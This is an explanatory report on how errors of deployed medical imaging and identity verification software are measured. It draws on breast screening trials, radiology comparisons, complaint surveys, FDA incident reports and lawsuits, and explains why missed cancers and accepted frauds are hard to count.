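Screening programmes have run mammography software on scans from hundreds of thousands of women and then tracked who developed cancer. Hospitals have compared the results of other imaging software with their radiologists' routine reports. Identity services also process large numbers of applicants, but their records rarely show which decisions were wrong.

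### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI inside a working breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, a commercial product that scores exams from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

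The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
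| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which a screening programme recalled 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. AI support cut the number of readings by 44%.

The trial mainly tested whether less human reading would miss more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than usual. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the workflow narrowly passed. The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the difference is about 11 cancers (roughly 82 versus 93) and chance could easily produce it. The cancer news site ecancer nevertheless reported that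 AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs some interpretation. The trial's sensitivity is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With the other group's interval cancer rate, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%, so most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused illness. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but results from the next screening round would be better evidence, because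 the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if AI found them early.

In November 2026, England launched a larger trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). British women normally wait three years between screenings, so a full count of interval cancers will take several more years.

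### What interval cancers count

A woman who develops symptoms will usually see a doctor whatever the software's result, and a cancer registry will record the diagnosis. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are therefore the best routine evidence of missed cases. They were also common before AI. Germany's breast screening programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read every exam, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

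Many interval cancers are not reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers classed 8 of 46 interval cancers as clear misses and another 10 as having significant but minimal signs. The reviewers knew that each woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see. Counts of interval cancers also leave out slow-growing tumours that a radiologist missed at one screening and found at the next.

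A randomised trial avoids much of this problem. New, fast-growing tumours should be equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference in interval cancers must come from how the exams were read. But the 106,000 women in MASAI had only about 175 interval cancers, and the results appeared three years after the last woman joined. Records can also be incomplete. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found gaps in British clinics' local databases and had to add known interval cancers to match the rates in a national system.

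Software also has trouble with these cancers. In Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers. Even a high score may not help if the software marks the wrong place. In the review of 46 interval cancers, the software located 16 correctly and marked the wrong place in 11. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers women with previous breast surgery or a biopsy clip in the breast. The software gave low scores to 8 of their 18 interval cancers and marked the right place in only 3.

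Another test can find missed cancers sooner. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women with a normal mammogram result and an AI risk score in the top 6.9% to have an MRI scan or not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among the women who had an MRI. This is good evidence that software can point to cancers that an ordinary reading misses. But the trial offered no MRI to women with low scores, so it can't show how many women with cancer the software rated as low risk.

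### PRAIM and the "normal" tag

The PRAIM study covers far more women than MASAI, but it wasn't randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, whose software the sites used. The software tagged exams that looked clearly normal. If a radiologist called an exam normal despite a high safety net score, an alert prompted them to look again.

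Radiologists chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to get through the exams tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. The exams read with AI and those read without it therefore came from different mixes of patients, so the researchers adjusted for this with a method called overlap weighting. They estimated the probability e that a given pair of radiologists would use the AI viewer for an exam with a given tag. An exam read with AI counted as 1 − e, and one read without it counted as e. If a pair used AI for 90 of 100 exams with the same tag, those 90 would count as 0.1 each and the other 10 as 0.9 each, giving each group a total weight of 9.

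| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The weighting more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Eisemann and colleagues tested their method in several ways, including with a placebo "intervention" that correctly showed almost no effect. Still, their result depends much more on statistical adjustment than MASAI's does.

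More than half of the weighted gain was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. MASAI's gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers instead. PRAIM had no interval cancer results when Eisemann and colleagues published, so it could not show whether the extra detections prevented later illness.

The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later diagnoses can show how often those rejections were correct.

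The normal tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams tagged normal, or about one in 7,700. Those not using it found 25 among 107,164, or about one in 4,300. Automation bias could explain this, since radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal and 30 seconds on exams with no tag or alert. But the two groups of radiologists and patients also differed, and with so few cancers the gap could be partly due to chance. If the tag caused the entire gap, it would have led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 detections from the safety net.

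### Should software clear exams alone?

These results also help to estimate what would happen if nobody read the exams that software classifies as normal. The cancers that radiologists now find among those exams would be missed.

| | Exams called normal | Cancers radiologists found among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, AI viewer | 154,891 | 20 | 1 in 7,700 |
| PRAIM, other viewers | 107,164 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 |
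| Norwegian records, 70% cleared | About 710,000 | 107 | 1 in 6,600 |

If a programme with 100,000 exams a year cleared 57% of them this way, as Vara's software would have done in PRAIM, the two German rates imply that it would miss between 7 and 13 cancers a year. The programme would cut its reading by more than half. It would also recall fewer healthy women, because radiologists using the AI viewer recalled 1,905 women whose exams were tagged normal and found cancer in only 20. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this arrangement and found that detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything.

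Other researchers get similar results with 3D mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports on a study of 30,724 Norwegian exams in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

These figures strongly support automatic clearing where radiologists are scarce and women would otherwise wait months for a result. The support is weaker where a programme has enough radiologists to read every exam and still keep the safety net. Such a programme should weigh the 7 to 13 missed cancers against the time saved, not against the extra cancers the safety net finds.

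Developers may also point to the software's high negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who don't have cancer. This value is almost always high in screening because few of the women screened have cancer. If 6 in 1,000 have it, software that cleared exams at random would have a negative predictive value of 99.4%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, cites a large US study in which software had a high negative predictive value but recalled more women than radiologists did.

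The main objection to automatic clearing is that it removes the radiologists who, in PRAIM, could find a missed cancer on the day of the exam. Checking a random sample of cleared exams would be of limited help, because at the German rates radiologists would have to read between 43,000 and 77,000 of them to find 10 missed cancers. A programme that adopts automatic clearing therefore needs a reliable link to a cancer registry.

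### Software compared with routine reports

Few other kinds of scan can be checked against a registry, so researchers usually compare the software's results with radiologists' reports and have experts settle the disagreements. In a study at Northwell Health, a US hospital group, Aidoc's software checked 3,856 CT scans for brain aneurysms. Radiologists wrote their reports without seeing its results, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026). According to O'Sullivan's *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (2026), the software found 55 aneurysms that were not in the radiologists' reports and missed 30 that were.

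The lead researcher, Shlomit Stein, concludes that radiologists who use AI will probably outperform those who don't. The study supports this only indirectly, because radiologists would have detected all 55 additional aneurysms only if they had accepted every correct alert. The software also raised 46 false alarms, and among outpatients, false alarms outnumbered the additional aneurysms.

The published figures also imply that the study counted only aneurysms found by the software or the radiologists. Sensitivities of 84.6% for the software and 71.8% for radiologists fit a total of 195 aneurysms, of which both found 110. If the two made mistakes independently, a standard estimate of the number both missed is

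missed by both ≈ found only by software × found only by radiologists / found by both

This gives 55 × 30 / 110 = 15 aneurysms missed by both. Including them would lower the software's sensitivity to 79% and the radiologists' to 67%. The true number is probably higher, because tiny aneurysms are hard for both to see. AuntMinnie's *AANS: AI shows accuracy in aneurysm detection* describes a larger study of a different product, in which the software found 150 aneurysms that reports had missed and missed 63 that radiologists had found. The same formula gives about 30 shared misses for that study.

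Other comparisons also fail to check for misses that software and radiologists share. Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius (2026), in *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion*, looked for blocked brain arteries in emergency CT scans from ten Swedish hospitals. Experts reread only the scans that the software or the radiologist had flagged as positive or doubtful. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, two radiologists and three products all called 3,517 of 3,902 head scans free of bleeding, and nobody checked those further. Among the remaining scans, software found eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, so two radiologists can agree and still be wrong.

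Software doesn't always miss fewer findings than radiologists do. The table compares the studies at Northwell and the Swedish hospitals with three others: *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, and *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*. The false alarm rates for aneurysms are calculated from the published counts.

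| Finding | Missed by software | Missed by radiologists | Software's false alarms | Radiologists' false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain aneurysm | 15.4% | 28.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Blocked brain artery | 18.3% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Bleeding after stroke treatment | 4.1% | 8.1% | 15.4% | 3.7% |
| Brain bleed, emergency scans | 4.1% | 1.1% | 12.7% | 0.2% |
| Stroke on MRI | 4.0% | 1.6% | 48.2% | 1.4% |

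The radiologists in the fourth row could see the software's results. They had only 4 false alarms, compared with the software's 293, so they must have dismissed nearly all of its false alarms. This result is more encouraging about human review than those of most experiments, perhaps because many false alarms on head scans are easy to recognize.

The blocked-artery study also separates reported errors from silent ones. The software gave no valid output for 227 of 3,031 scans and silently missed 40 of the 218 blockages it was designed to find.

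A few hospitals have acted on the software's findings during care. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, added software as an extra reader of CT scans for 10,333 patients. It led to the discovery of 51 overlooked liver lesions, 15 of them malignant, or about one cancer for every 700 patients. Radiologists amended 37 reports. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether these patients lived longer or how soon doctors would have found the cancers without the software.

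### History: retinal screening in Thai clinics

In one early deployment of medical AI, most of the trouble came from errors that the software reported. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), by Emma Beede and colleagues, describes the use of Google's software at 11 clinics in Thailand, where it checked photographs taken by nurses for diabetic eye disease. In the first six months, the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, so their photographs were often dim or blurred.

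Rejecting bad photographs was cautious, since a guess from one could have led to a patient with damaged eyes being told they were healthy. But patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another hospital, which could mean a long trip and time off work. Some of the rejected photographs looked readable to the nurses. Because everyone could see the problem, the clinics could respond by improving the lighting or taking a second photograph.

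Later studies also measured silent errors. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients in Thailand. The software detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, missing about one in 12, while retina specialists detected 84.8% with nearly the same specificity. Arthur Brant and colleagues (2025) had experts regrade images from a random sample of patients screened with Google's software in India, and reported in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* that the software had found about 97% of the most severe cases. Random sampling works better here than in breast screening because serious eye disease is much more common among people with diabetes than breast cancer is among women at screening.

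### Identity services and their pass rates

An identity service can easily count how many applicants pass. Britain's National Audit Office reported in *Investigation into Verify* (2019) that GOV.UK Verify, an earlier government sign-in service, had a success rate of 48%, compared with a forecast of 90%. Verify relied heavily on records as well as documents, so this rate is not a measure of computer vision. It also doesn't show how many of the people who did not pass were honest, or how many of those who passed were impostors.

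A pass rate combines several quantities that the operator can't see separately. Suppose two services each have 1,000 applicants.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, passed | 799 | 740 |
| Honest, refused or gave up | 191 | 160 |
| Fraudulent, passed | 1 | 60 |
| Fraudulent, refused or gave up | 9 | 40 |
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |

The operators of Service A and Service B both see 800 passes and 200 failures, even though Service A accepts 10% of frauds and Service B accepts 60%. A rise in the pass rate is just as ambiguous, because it could come from better software, honest applicants having better phones, or criminals finding a forgery that works.

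In-person checks resolve only some of the refusals. If 50 of the 200 applicants who failed go to a post office and 48 pass there, it is still unknown how many of the other 150 were wrongly refused, and they may differ from the people who had the time and transport to go.

Investigators sometimes find false accepts. In one California unemployment fraud case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man had passed checks by ID.me, a private identity company, using fake driving licences that combined other people's details with his own photo. He wore wigs in some of the selfies. The face comparison was correct each time, and the error was accepting the fake licences. Cases like this show that false accepts happen, but dividing the known cases by the number of applicants would give only a minimum rate. That rate would also rise if investigators worked harder, even if the software had not changed.

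### Monitoring without correct answers

Operators who don't have correct answers to compare against can still track changes in the input images, the output scores, or how often people disagree with the software. Each can give an early warning, but none measures the error rate.

PRAIM is an example of tracking scores. Vara had used older data to set thresholds that would tag an average of 60% of exams as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. These close matches suggest that nothing had gone badly wrong with the images or the software. The small shortfall in normal tags could have come from differences in patients or X-ray machines. The tags alone can't show whether more cancers were being missed.

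When disease is rare, these totals may barely change even if the software becomes much less accurate. Suppose a clinic examines 10,000 women a month, 60 of whom have cancer. The software flags 90% of the women with cancer and 3% of the healthy women, or 54 + 298 = 352 in all. If its sensitivity falls by half, it will flag 27 + 298 = 325. A drop that large would occur by chance in roughly one month out of 14, so the clinic would probably ignore it, even though the software would be missing 27 more cancers a month.

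Tracking the images a system receives can detect a new scanner or a blurred camera, but not a new forgery that looks like the genuine cards the software already accepts. In identity checks, the same face appearing under several names shows that something is wrong, even though every individual check passed. A fraudster who uses each face only once would not be caught this way.

Disagreement with human readers is easier to interpret, but it isn't the same as error. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software and the radiologist's report differed in some way on 546 of 650 scans. A specialist reviewed the differences and sided with the report in all but two. A hospital that treated each disagreement as a possible missed nodule would have wasted a lot of time.

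High agreement can be misleading too. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that Aidoc's software for detecting blood clots in the lungs matched radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans. Reviewing the roughly 700 disagreements is manageable, but it would not reveal clots that both the software and the radiologists missed, because those scans count as agreements. If radiologists begin to follow the software more closely, agreement will rise even if they are copying its mistakes.

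Software updates make missed cancers harder to measure. Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the AI models, so by the time data on interval cancers are available, they partly reflect versions that the clinics no longer use. Early results, which cover only cancers found at screening, can also make an update look better than it is. In the Norwegian comparison, the newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

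### What each sector can learn from its own operation

Even without a registry, emergency radiology departments can find some errors that went unnoticed at first by following patients who return to hospital, but a missed aneurysm may stay harmless and undiscovered for life.

Identity services could create a partial substitute for a registry by rechecking a random sample of accepted applicants with stronger evidence, such as the chip in a passport or an inspection of the card by trained staff. Suppose one accepted applicant in 1,800 is a fraudster, as in the first worked example. A recheck of 10,000 people would find about six fraudsters, enough to estimate that the true rate is between one in 4,500 and one in 760. This rough estimate would still distinguish a service with a small problem from one like Service B, where one accepted applicant in 13 is a fraudster.

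This would work only if people took part. A woman with an interval cancer appears in the registry because she needs treatment, but a fraudster has good reason to ignore a request to bring the original card to a post office. Some honest people would ignore it too, so the operator could not count everyone who failed to appear as a fraudster. The operator could narrow the range of possible fraud counts by following up with these people in other ways, such as writing to the address that the issuing agency holds for the real cardholder.

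## Complaints, incident reports and surveys of people affected

People wrongly refused by an identity check know at once, while missed tumours and accepted forgeries may go unnoticed for years. Complaints, incident reports and lawsuits are therefore poor evidence of how many errors of each kind occur, though they are good evidence of how errors harm people.

### People with facial differences

In 2024, the campaign group Face Equality International surveyed people with scars, birthmarks, facial paralysis and other facial differences about face recognition. It advertised the survey on social media for a little over a month. *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports the answers of 60 people, mostly from Britain and the US. The table shows how often each technology worked for those who had tried it. A dash means the group did not publish a figure.

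| | Never | Occasionally | Sometimes | Usually | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12% | 23% | 23% | – | 27% |
| Bank and similar secure apps | 14% | 4% | 29% | – | 21% |
| Unlocking a phone | 8% | 14% | – | 43% | 19% |

Some respondents described what happened after a failure. One was locked out of a bank account, and the bank had to contact its head office to turn off the face check. Another had a job offer that depended on a criminal record check, but could not upload identification because apps such as Yoti and the Post Office's did not accept the face as real. A third could not register with an online medical service, found nobody to help, sent a support ticket and gave up. All three noticed the error themselves and bore most of the consequences, and only the bank customer mentioned getting it fixed.

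The percentages need more caution than the stories. With at most 60 answers to each question, the 12% for whom e-gates never worked can't be more than seven people. People with bad experiences also had more reason to take part. If a bank app failed for 10% of people with facial differences, and those people were five times as likely as the rest to answer, they would make up 36% of the sample:

0.1 × 5 / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.36

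The figures could also miss some of the worst-affected people, because anyone who avoids face checks altogether would not count as having tried them.

Face Equality International acknowledges that its sample may not be representative. Some respondents couldn't tell whether their face or an ordinary technical fault had caused the problem. E-gates also fail other travellers, and the survey had no comparison group. More than half of the respondents said that their condition affects how their face moves. The organisation suspects that liveness checks that ask people to blink may be part of the cause, but it received too few answers to test this.

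The survey is still evidence that people with facial differences have trouble with checks in banking, travel and hiring, and that some services offer no easy way around a refusal. It can't show how common these problems are, and neither can the US government's test of complete products, because it had no separate category for facial differences.

### A courier locked out of work

Pa Edrissa Manjang began delivering food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. Couriers had to pass a selfie check to get work through the app. Uber introduced the check to satisfy its UK licensing requirements, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*. Manjang repeatedly had trouble with the check, and in 2021 Uber Eats removed him from the platform, telling him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photos, according to his lawyers, Bates Wells.

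Manjang filed a claim against Uber Eats in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. The company tried to have the claim thrown out, but the judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, before a full hearing. Uber Eats did not admit liability, according to *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, a presentation by the EHRC, Britain's equality watchdog. *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, by BBC News, reports that the company reinstated Manjang and that he was still working for it at the time of the settlement.

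Manjang was the first to notice the error. Uber Eats settled his claim with a payment about two and a half years after he filed it. The equality watchdog and a drivers' union funded his case, and a courier without that support would probably have given up much earlier.

Uber said that its identity check "includes robust human review", according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case*. If people did review Manjang's photos, they failed to prevent his removal, which would not be surprising because even trained passport officers often misjudge unfamiliar faces. The case settled early, so no tribunal examined what any reviewers saw or how they decided.

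For the same reason, the case doesn't prove that the software was racially biased. Moss describes it as "ethnically-biased", but this was still an allegation when the case ended. The allegation is plausible because four of the five products in the US government's test had high refusal rates for people with darker skin. Only a test of Uber's system could confirm it, and one courier's experience isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

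### The UK passport photo checker

Operators sometimes know about a problem before anyone complains. The UK Home Office introduced an automated checker for passport photos in 2016. The department had found in its own research that people with very light or very dark skin had difficulty providing an acceptable picture, but "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy", according to a document quoted in Biometric Update's *UK knowingly deploys biased facial recognition passport checking system*. The document was released in 2019 through a freedom of information request. Two Black people had also publicized the errors they encountered.

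The UK passport photo checker tests whether a photo follows rules such as having a closed mouth and a neutral expression. It does not check whose face the photo shows. Its mistakes can be obvious to the applicant. For example, it flagged one woman's mouth as looking open when it was plainly closed, according to Biometric Update's *A year later and UK passport biometric face scan system still favors white males*.

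In 2020, the BBC submitted more than 1,000 photos of politicians to the checker. The checker rated the following shares as poor quality.

| | Darker skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 22% | 14% |
| Men | 15% | 9% |

Some of the photos may really have broken the rules, so these figures are not false reject rates. The quality of politicians' portraits could also differ between groups. Even so, the pattern fits what the Home Office had found before 2016 and suggests that the problem lasted at least four years.

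The Home Office replied that applicants could override the checker and submit their photo anyway. Biometric Update objects that the software also warned them that this could cause problems with their application. Applicants therefore had to take more photos or risk a delay. In 2020, a government spokeswoman said that 9 million people had used the system and that it was improving. Average performance could improve without the gap between groups narrowing. The BBC's figures are six years old, so they don't show how the checker performs in 2026.

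### Victims who find out late

When a system accepts a forged document, the victim may be someone who has never used the service. In the California unemployment fraud case, the fake licences combined other people's details with the fraudster's own photo. People whose details are used this way may find out only when a tax form lists benefits they never received, or when an agency tells them they already have an account.

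Even then, the victim is likely to report a crime, not a computer vision error. They know that someone opened an account in their name, but not whether the fraudster used a forged card, a stolen genuine card or no card at all. To count the case as a false accept, an investigator would have to trace the account to a particular check and find out what the software accepted, which may be impossible if the service has deleted the images. The bank or agency may cover the loss, but the victim still has to spend time proving that the debt is someone else's.

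A fraudster who invents an identity leaves no such victim to complain. The lender may simply record an unpaid loan.

### Reports to the FDA

US hospitals, manufacturers and importers must by law report certain medical device incidents to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Reportable incidents include deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

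Most AI imaging software has almost no adverse event reports. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* searched for reports about software-only AI products. Ten product categories, covering 244 authorized devices, had no adverse event reports or recalls. These devices included 83 triage and notification products, 32 for detecting or diagnosing suspected cancers and 9 for finding fractures. A few other categories had a single report each, including the category for software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs.

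Hardian Health, a consultancy, considers three explanations: nobody uses the products, they make no mistakes, or nobody reports the mistakes. It favours the last, and evidence from hospitals supports this. At Northwell Health alone, Aidoc's software missed 30 brain aneurysms that radiologists had reported. But failing to report a mistake doesn't necessarily break the law. If a radiologist catches an aneurysm the software missed during routine work, the patient isn't harmed, and the hospital may not regard the miss as a malfunction.

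The number of reports also depends on how carefully the manufacturer looks for errors and reports them. HeartFlow sells software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans. According to Hardian Health, the category that contains its products has 137 reports, largely because the company reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. A hospital that chose the product with the fewest reports could therefore pass over the company that checks its results most carefully.

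In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of them. Most were about two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor. Neither reads medical scans, so the total is a very poor measure of the accuracy of imaging software.

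### Why a wrong output seldom becomes a report

Babic and colleagues point out that a single wrong answer may not count as a malfunction. If well-calibrated software gives a patient an 80% chance of disease, the patient may still be healthy. Poor calibration shows up only across a large group of patients, but the reporting system collects incidents one at a time.

Doctors may also stop using a bad product without reporting it. Babic and colleagues give the example of triage software that doctors find so unhelpful that they ignore it. Unhelpfulness isn't normally reportable, so the manufacturer and the FDA might never learn of the problem.

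When the software and the doctor both miss a disease, nobody knows there is anything to report. Radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some imaging software from review before sale, arguing that radiologists would readily notice changes that affected safety by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA rejected this argument in April 2026, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency replied that a patient's true condition may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct flag from a false alarm without a biopsy. The FDA also cited the limits of monitoring products after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

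The reports that do exist often lack basic facts. None of the 943 that Babic and colleagues studied gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional. This makes it hard to notice when errors begin after a software update or cluster at one hospital. The higher rates of missed disease that audits have measured in some patient groups would be just as hard to find from these reports.

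One HeartFlow report shows how hard it can be to assign a cause. In January 2019, the analysis gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had severe chest pain, which led to a CT scan that showed the result was wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for a procedure to examine the heart's arteries. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that one of its analysts had made the mistake, not the software. The report still appears in the database as an injury linked to an AI device.

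Recalls provide further evidence but also miss problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices, only 26 had a report or notice about a wrong or unexpected output. Companies had recalled 10 of those 26, compared with 33 of the other 877, so such reports and notices seem to be a useful warning. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source.

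Recalls were more common for products that combined software with hardware (12.1%) than for stand-alone software (2.1%). Hardware can fail in more ways, but its failures are also easier to see. A company may also correct software through an ordinary update rather than a recall. An earlier study of recalls left out updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

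### What the press found in the reports

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 MAUDE reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total is much larger than Hardian Health's figures would suggest, mainly because the FDA's list includes surgical equipment, heart monitors and other hardware with some AI in it.

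One report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images of fetuses, "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The report did not mention harm to a patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. Neither the report nor the company's reply shows how often the software mislabels images.

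Manufacturers can also dispute whether a reported error happened. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. These monitors analyse electrical signals, not images, but reports of computer vision errors can be disputed in the same way. Medtronic reviewed all 16 cases and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It said that some of the others involved problems with displaying data, but declined to explain every case fully. The public reports alone are not enough to establish how many events the monitors missed.

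Reuters also found a sharp rise in reports about TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the medical device company Acclarent added AI to the system in 2021. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The rise is a good reason to investigate, but the reports don't show how many operations used TruDi in each period. If surgeons used it far more often after 2021, reports would have risen even if the AI had changed nothing.

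### Lawsuits and blame

Two patients who had surgery with the TruDi system have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a stroke after sinus surgery in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one on the day of her operation in May 2023. Both say that an artery was damaged and that the system's AI contributed to the injury. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which owns Acclarent, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link. Reuters could not verify the claims, and both cases were still open in February 2026.

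These cases concern the position of surgical instruments, not a disease that software missed. When a diagnosis is wrong, it may be easier to hold the doctor liable than the software company. Physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases involving AI, although hospitals can be liable too, according to AJMC (2026). Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall, told the journal he expects software companies to be better able to protect themselves from liability.

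In an experiment, Grayson Baird of Brown University and his colleagues presented potential jurors with cases in which a patient or family had sued over an abnormality that a radiologist had missed. Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if AI had detected the abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Telling them how often the AI made mistakes reduced this effect. The study recruited 1,334 US adults, who answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, according to 2 Minute Medicine. The size of the effect could differ in court, where jurors hear from experts and discuss the case with each other.

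If the result holds in court, a patient may have a stronger case when the doctor overruled a correct warning from the software than when both missed the disease and there was no warning to ignore. Doctors would also have a legal reason to follow the software's flags even when their own judgement is better, which could add to automation bias.

### How complaints distort the mix of errors

In identity checks, a wrongful refusal is much more likely to produce a complaint than a wrongful acceptance. The error counts in the table are close to those for the product that accepted 13.8% of fakes in the government's document test, but the chances that an error is reported are invented for illustration.

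| | Errors | Chance that someone reports it | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest person refused | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Fraud accepted | 140 | 2% | 2.8 |

Accepted frauds make up 19% of the errors but only about 2% of the reports. If the operator responds to the complaints by loosening the threshold, and this halves the wrongful refusals and doubles the accepted frauds, expected reports fall from about 123 to 66. The system then appears to have improved, even though it accepts 140 more frauds.

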